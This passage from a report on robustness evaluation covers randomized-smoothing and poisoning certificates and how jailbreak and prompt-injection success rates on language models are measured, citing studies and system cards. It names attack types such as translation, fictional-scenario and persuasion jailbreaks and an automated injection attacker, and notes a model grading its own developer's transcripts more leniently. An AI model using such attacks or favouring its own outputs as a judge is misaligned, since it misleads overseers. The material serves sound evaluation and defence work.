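In practice, the tester has to estimate p_A. Cohen and colleagues' procedure picks the most common answer from 100 noisy copies, then uses 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower confidence limit for that answer's probability. It uses 1 minus that limit as p_B, and abstains if the limit is not above one half. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies give that answer, the certified radius is 0.63, slightly less than the 0.64 for a p_A of exactly 0.9. With 900 out of 1,000, it would be about 0.55.

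They set the failure probability to 0.001, so for any one input there is at most a 0.1% chance that the random draws lead the procedure to certify too large a radius. If the certificate is correct, no change within the radius succeeds, so the 0.1% is not the share of changes that succeed. Over 10,000 test images, the expected number of incorrect certificates is at most 10, so certified accuracy from smoothing is a lower bound with high probability, not with certainty.

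Smoothing has practical drawbacks:

- Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. An ordinary prediction with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images.
- An attacker can force more abstentions with changes just inside the certified radius, by bringing the vote close to a tie. This matters if a refusal counts as a success for the attacker.
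- Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the best noise level for a radius of 0.5 was 0.25, which gave a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49%. For a radius of 3, the best level was 1.0, and these accuracies fell to 44% and 12%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image. The proof still holds if the chosen level stays constant throughout the certified region, and a second smoothed model certifies that it does. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by a relative 15.6% over earlier methods that adapt the noise. Predictions took about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

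### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

The size of the gap depends on whether the two figures come from the same model. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both on pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design. They trained one of each pair by ordinary adversarial training and the other to be easy to certify. The budgets are L∞:

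| Data and budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Certified | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
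| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The true robust accuracy of the certified CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 lies within a range of less than one point, while that of its adversarially trained counterpart could be anywhere from about 0% to 42%. The adversarially trained model may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it. The zeros are also rough estimates, because Melis and colleagues tried to verify only the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. If 26% of a model's images were certifiable, verification would still fail on all ten about 5% of the time.

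The gap between the best models of each kind is much larger. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.39%, from a special design called SortNet with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. The leading model on *RobustBench* has an accuracy under attack 33 points above SortNet's certified accuracy and a clean accuracy 39 points above SortNet's. Certified training explains only part of this gap. According to Brau and colleagues, the best CIFAR-10 model under attack was trained on 300 million generated images, whereas Melis and colleagues used small networks and the standard training data. With the same design and data, certified training lowered accuracy under attack by about 5 points and clean accuracy by about 20.

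Robust models without certification also lose clean accuracy, though usually less than certified ones. On ImageNet at 4/255, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust models have 8.5 points lower clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same design.

Certified models have improved considerably for L2 budgets. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of up to 2 billion parameters with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The CIFAR-10 smoothing results below are the highest of those compared in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), and the ImageNet smoothing result is from Cohen and colleagues (2019).

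| Data and L2 budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Smoothing | 80.1% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Smoothing | 57% | 37% |

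At the smallest budget on CIFAR-10, a certified model now has almost the clean accuracy of the *RobustBench* leader. At larger budgets, smoothing results from 2019 are still ahead, but smoothing's guarantees are probabilistic and take far more computation.

### Certificates against poisoning

A poisoning certificate limits how many training examples the attacker can add or remove, not how far he can change an input. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one by splitting the training data:

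1. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of k groups, using only the example's own content. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. They train a separate sub-model on each group, with fixed random seeds so that the same data always produces the same sub-model.
3. The sub-models vote on each test input, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the label with the lower class number wins.

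Adding or removing one example changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 150 sub-models vote for "dog" and 60 for "cat", the runner-up. Each vote that switches from "dog" to "cat" reduces the lead of 90 by two, so after 45 changes the vote is tied at 105 each. If "dog" has the lower class number, it still wins and the certificate is 45. If "cat" does, the certificate is 44. In general it is

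(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two labels, the certificate is the smallest result over all the rivals.

Altering an example counts as two changes because it removes the old version and adds a new one, which may be assigned to a different group. A certificate of 45 changes therefore covers up to 22 altered examples.

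The theorem holds for any starting dataset, so a developer can use it on data that may already contain poison. A certificate of 45 then means that removing up to 45 poisoned examples would not change the answer. This also works for an input with a backdoor trigger, if the developer computes the certificate for that input.

More sub-models allow larger certificates, up to k/2, but each sub-model learns from less data. The last column below gives the number of additions or removals at which certified accuracy is 50%:

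| Data | Sub-models | Accuracy of one sub-model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

A certificate for nine changes covers only four altered images out of 50,000. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the best attack on networks trained from scratch usually failed even with 500 altered images. The models are different, but the contrast suggests a wide unexplored range between the number of altered images that certificates cover and the number that known attacks need.

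A narrower threat model allows much stronger guarantees. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every sub-model can learn from all the images but only its own group's labels. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 sub-models, this version withstood 392 label flips and had a clean accuracy of 89.0%.

These certificates are conservative in two ways. First, they assume that a single poisoned example is enough to switch a sub-model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows that knowledge of the sub-models can give larger certificates. Second, they allow the attacker to choose new poison for each test input. This is appropriate for an attack on one chosen photograph, but an attacker who wants to cause many errors has to cause them all with one poisoned dataset. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language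 Generation* (2026) gives a certificate for a set of test inputs that share a single poisoning budget.

Splitting the data among sub-models may still be close to the best possible defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, this method comes within a constant factor of the highest achievable robustness when the sub-models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

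### Attackers outside the guarantee

A certificate covers one input, one norm and one budget. The radius of 0.64 from the smoothing example covers a change of 2 grey levels to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, which has an L2 size of 0.43, but not a change of 8 levels, which has a size of 1.74. In a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, which has more values, changing each value by a single grey level already gives an L2 size of 1.5. A certificate for small changes also does not cover a cropped or rotated image that exceeds the budget, however natural it looks, so the dispute over whether norm budgets describe real attackers applies to proofs as much as to attacks.

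A guarantee against attacks at one stage also does not apply to attacks at another. A model with a backdoor can have valid evasion certificates on ordinary images if the trigger is larger than the certified radius. A poisoning certificate for an unaltered photograph does not cover changes to that photograph at test time.

*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness is still far from being able to secure deployed systems. Language models are particularly hard to certify. According to Brau and colleagues, their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form, and nobody has certified a network with such layers at distances comparable to those for image networks. Researchers have begun to certify text classifiers against a limited number of edits to the input, but an attacker who can write the whole prompt is not bound by that limit.

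## Measuring attack success on language models

Testers can check a classifier's answer against the input's label, but a language model produces free text, so they have to decide which answers count as failures. Attacks on language models also usually have no perturbation budget. A test therefore starts with a list of *goals*, such as harmful requests that the model should refuse. A *judge*, which may be a person, a rule or another language model, decides whether the attack achieved each goal.

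Most tests of attacks on language models involve one of two kinds. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to make the model comply with a request that its developer prohibits. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides an instruction in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for someone else.

### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the chance of survival for patients in general. Three things define that probability:

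- the goal distribution, meaning which requests attackers make and how often they make each one;
- the success criterion, meaning what an answer must contain to count as a failure of the system, as an expert applying a written policy would decide;
- the attack conditions, which include the method, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the model's settings.

In practice, evaluators use a list of test prompts in place of the goal distribution and a judge in place of the expert. Two ASRs can be compared if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each ASR measures its own probability accurately. A larger sample of prompts does not fix a mismatch between those probabilities, just as enrolling more patients would not justify comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

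Mismatches are common because researchers use the same name for different quantities. Suppose a tester tries three prompt templates once each on 100 goals. Template A succeeds on 30 goals, B on 25 and C on 20, and at least one of them succeeds on 55. The success rate could be reported as 25% of attempts, 30% of goals for the best template, or 55% of goals for any template. Chouldechova and colleagues found one paper that used "Top-1" for the best template's rate and another that used it for the share of goals on which any template succeeded. If the tester picked the best template using the same 100 goals, 30% is also a slightly high estimate of its success rate on new goals.

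Chouldechova and colleagues limit their criticism to rates that people use for comparisons, and do not object to tests that only look for weaknesses.

### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

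1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 1%, this is 1% for one try and 98% for 392.

In 2023, Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG, an established gradient-based attack, on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method sampled 392 answers per goal, eight under each of 49 output settings, and counted a success if the best one passed the judge. GCG got one answer per goal. The two figures therefore do not show which attack is better. A fairer test would have also given GCG 392 tries, using the prompts it had generated during its search.

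Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 answers per prompt under each setting. The average single-try success rate on this model stayed near 20%, except at the highest *temperatures* (the temperature controls how random the answers are). But the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature, because higher temperatures gave a small chance of success to many prompts that previously had none. For example, if two of ten prompts always succeed and the other eight never do, the single-try and best-of-49 rates are both 20%. If all ten succeed on a fifth of tries, the single-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

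Repeated sampling is a strong baseline for any attack that gets many tries. On 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), asking a smaller Llama 2 model each question 50 times at a high temperature gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the comparison reached 0.88 on that model with about as many tries, and most were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap of 0.05 means little.

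*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. With one Llama 2 answer to each of 50 harmful requests, none of three judges found a success. With 100 answers to each unchanged request, the ASR was 100% according to a keyword rule and 50% according to a language model. Some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant, so the choice of judge matters even more when there are many answers to choose from.

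The number of tries allowed can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests led one that uses fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 answers per goal and the other only one. When both could collect at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues had also reduced the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

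Testers should measure the success rate at each K rather than calculate it from the single-attempt average. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for prompt injection of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every goal had a 4.7% chance per attempt, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, so either some goals are much harder than average or the attempts on each goal were far from independent.

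### Errors by the judge

Let α be the true probability of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises (the true positive rate), and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes (the false positive rate). Out of all answers, a share α are real successes, and the judge counts TPR × α of them. The remaining 1 − α are failures, and it counts FPR × (1 − α) of those. Adding the two gives

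expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally vulnerable systems and still make one look safer. In their example, half of all attacks on each system succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The error rates below follow from the figures they give:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 50% | 50% |
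| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more real successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true probability by rearranging the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For B, this is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. The correction needs a sample of answers with reliable human labels for each system and each attack. When success is rare, a small error in the FPR can change the result a lot. With an ASR of 6%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the true rate is about 1.2%. If the FPR is really 3%, the true rate is 3.4%, nearly three times as high.

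Repeated attempts also increase false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model that gives 100 answers per goal will have a measured ASR of 63%.

Judges make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Which model looked more vulnerable therefore depended on the judge.

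Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight attacks. The keyword rule counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second judge is a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third is a language model that follows the instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring method. It marks whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if so, 0 if not) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

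(1 − r) × (s + c − 2)/8,

and an answer succeeds if it scores above 0.5. Ratings of 3 and 4 give 0.625, a success, while two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, a failure. These are the pooled rates over three models and 50 requests for four of the attacks and for unaltered requests:

| Type of attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
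| Automated revision (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts these answers as successes because they contain no refusal, but they don't help the attacker.

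The other disagreements are harder to settle because Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual answers, and the judges differed in how they chose among several answers to the same request. The classifier gave a much higher rate than the language model for translation and a much lower one for fictional scenarios, so neither judge is consistently stricter. The classifier comes from Huang and colleagues' 2023 study, and Chouldechova and colleagues also used it when they measured 0.83 for plain resampling. That figure may therefore be quite inaccurate, although the arithmetic of repeated attempts does not depend on it.

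### Prompts that break no policy

Even with a perfect judge, a test is not valid if its prompts do not represent the goals. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories that the policies of large AI companies prohibit. Between 31% and 52% of the prompts succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model, and in some categories the share reached 80% to 94%. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless.

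Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found many of the second kind. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, and no reasonable reading of the companies' policies forbids answering that. They also compared the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Several prompts named no candidate or issue and asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, so a model could truthfully say yes and produce nothing.

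Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks worked especially well in this category, with an ASR above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. The prompts are too weak to support that conclusion. A higher rate in one category may only mean that its prompts were easier. Comparing categories makes sense if the prompts reflect what real users ask, because the rates then measure how often the system fails those users in each category.

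The 0.83 rate for resampling comes from the same 160 prompts, so it includes some answers to harmless questions. This makes it a weaker measure of danger, but matters less when the rate is used as a baseline for the 17 jailbreaks, which were tested on the same prompts.

### Is this harder than testing image classifiers?

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks that make small changes to images. They identify three faults in using language models as judges. First, the judges are less reliable than people, and many count any answer that is not a refusal as a success. Second, an attack can fool the judge along with the model, so a successful attack is recorded as a failure. Third, a defence may filter answers with a model similar to the judge. If the defence uses the judge itself and blocks everything it flags, the ASR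 is zero by construction, even if the defence lets through every harmful answer that the judge misses.

Human judges are only a partial solution, because someone without expert knowledge cannot tell whether a set of dangerous technical instructions would work. Tests are also difficult to repeat when developers update their hosted models without announcing it. Some successes are trivial because the model only repeats harmful text that the user has just supplied.

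Rando and colleagues also record opposing views. One is that the problems are messier because researchers now study real security risks instead of toy ones. Another is that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler than adversarial images, since the developer only has to prevent a behaviour in every context, whereas a classifier must still be able to give every label in the right context. A third is that layers of imperfect safeguards may make successful attacks unlikely enough, even without a formal guarantee.

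The second reply is strongest where the behaviour is an event that a program can detect. If a prompt injection is meant to make an AI agent send a file to a certain address, the tester can check whether the file arrived, and the judge is about as reliable as the label on an image. The reply is much weaker for harmful advice, where most of the difficulty is in recognising the behaviour.

With either kind of goal, a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested 12 defences, and its attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them. The original evaluations had reported rates near zero for most of the 12.

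### Attack success rates in system cards

Developers of large models publish *system cards*, reports on the tests they ran before release. Some cards now give success rates for several numbers of attempts and for each *surface*, the kind of environment the model works in. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, injections failed in all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In its coverage of a later Claude card, VentureBeat said that other developers did not break their results down by surface.

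Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, contains enough detail to apply the framework. (Anthropic released a newer version in November, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) Three of its prompt injection tests differ in almost every element:

| | Public benchmark | Coding test | Browser test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 37 scenarios | 40 scenarios | 110 environments |
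| Source of the attacks | 1,804 attacks from human competitions | Shade, an automated attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Attempts per goal | 1, 10 and 15 | 200 | 10 |
| Fable 5.1, single attempts | 0.1% | 9.26% | 2.64% |
| Fable 5.1, goals achieved at least once | 1.0% with 15 attempts | 31 of 40 | 10 of 110 |

All these figures were measured without Anthropic's safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection. The figures estimate different probabilities, so the spread from 0.1% to 9.26% does not by itself show that Fable 5.1 is weakest at coding. The public benchmark uses attacks that others had already written, and the browser attacks were aimed at an older model. Only the coding attacker had trained on the scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, because real attackers rarely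 know the target in such detail or get 200 attempts without being noticed.

The success criterion is clearest in the browser test, where a program checks whether the injection worked. Anthropic reports the attempts and scenarios for the coding test but does not describe the judge.

In the coding test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). The first figure measures how often a single attempt works, and the second measures how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. Successes were spread very unevenly across scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, almost no scenario would get through 200 attempts without a successful attack, yet nine did.

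Attacker effort made the largest difference. Gray Swan, the company that develops Shade, trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios. These results are for models that reason before answering:

| Model | Earlier attacker, attempts | Earlier attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
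| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 under the earlier attacker, but it was the most vulnerable of the four models under the stronger one. Anthropic will now use the stronger attacker as its main coding test. Citing Nasr and colleagues' paper, it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give false reassurance.

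The comparison is also complicated because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a safety classifier blocks a request on certain subjects, such as cybersecurity. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response in the earlier coding test and about 64% in the stronger one. Every successful attack in the stronger test came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a success.

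The 56.87% rate is the relevant one under this threat model for someone deciding whether to use the product, because customers also get answers from the older model, Opus 4.8, but it is misleading as a measure of Fable 5.1 itself. If each request corresponds to one attempt, the attack succeeded on about 89% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered. The zero successes out of 2,826 are not a fair measure of Fable 5.1 either, because the classifier selected which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so they were not a random sample.

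The public benchmark allows comparison with other developers. With 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard classifiers but without protection specific to prompt injection, while Anthropic understands that the other models ran as publicly available, possibly with extra safeguards. This difference would tend to favour the other models, so it cannot explain Claude's lead. Anthropic also left out models that the competitions had targeted, because attacks written for a particular model work better on it.

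For harmful requests, Anthropic reports the share of harmless responses, which is 1 minus the ASR. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of single requests, an ASR of 5.33%. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's website, the ASR was 0.47%. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. The grading flagged some answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail, so a narrower success criterion would have given a lower ASR. The card also reports how often the model refused harmless requests, which was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. Like clean accuracy for a classifier, this measures how well the model handles ordinary inputs.

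The judge may also favour some systems over others. Anthropic found that its own model Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. A developer that uses its own model as a judge should therefore hide from it which model produced each answer.

Small counts and wrong settings can also mislead. In the test of graphical computer use, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, a difference Anthropic treats as noise. The card also corrects earlier cards that labelled runs "without thinking" even though the models could reason before answering.

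Human testing is harder to express as a rate. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 produce working cyberattacks. It never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it obtained a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Whether those sessions count as successes depends on whether success is defined by what the model produces or by what the attacker obtains. Reporting the hours and requests at least shows how much effort the safeguards withstood. Willison (2026) discussed a different test, in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed, and warned that this gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for attempts of that kind.
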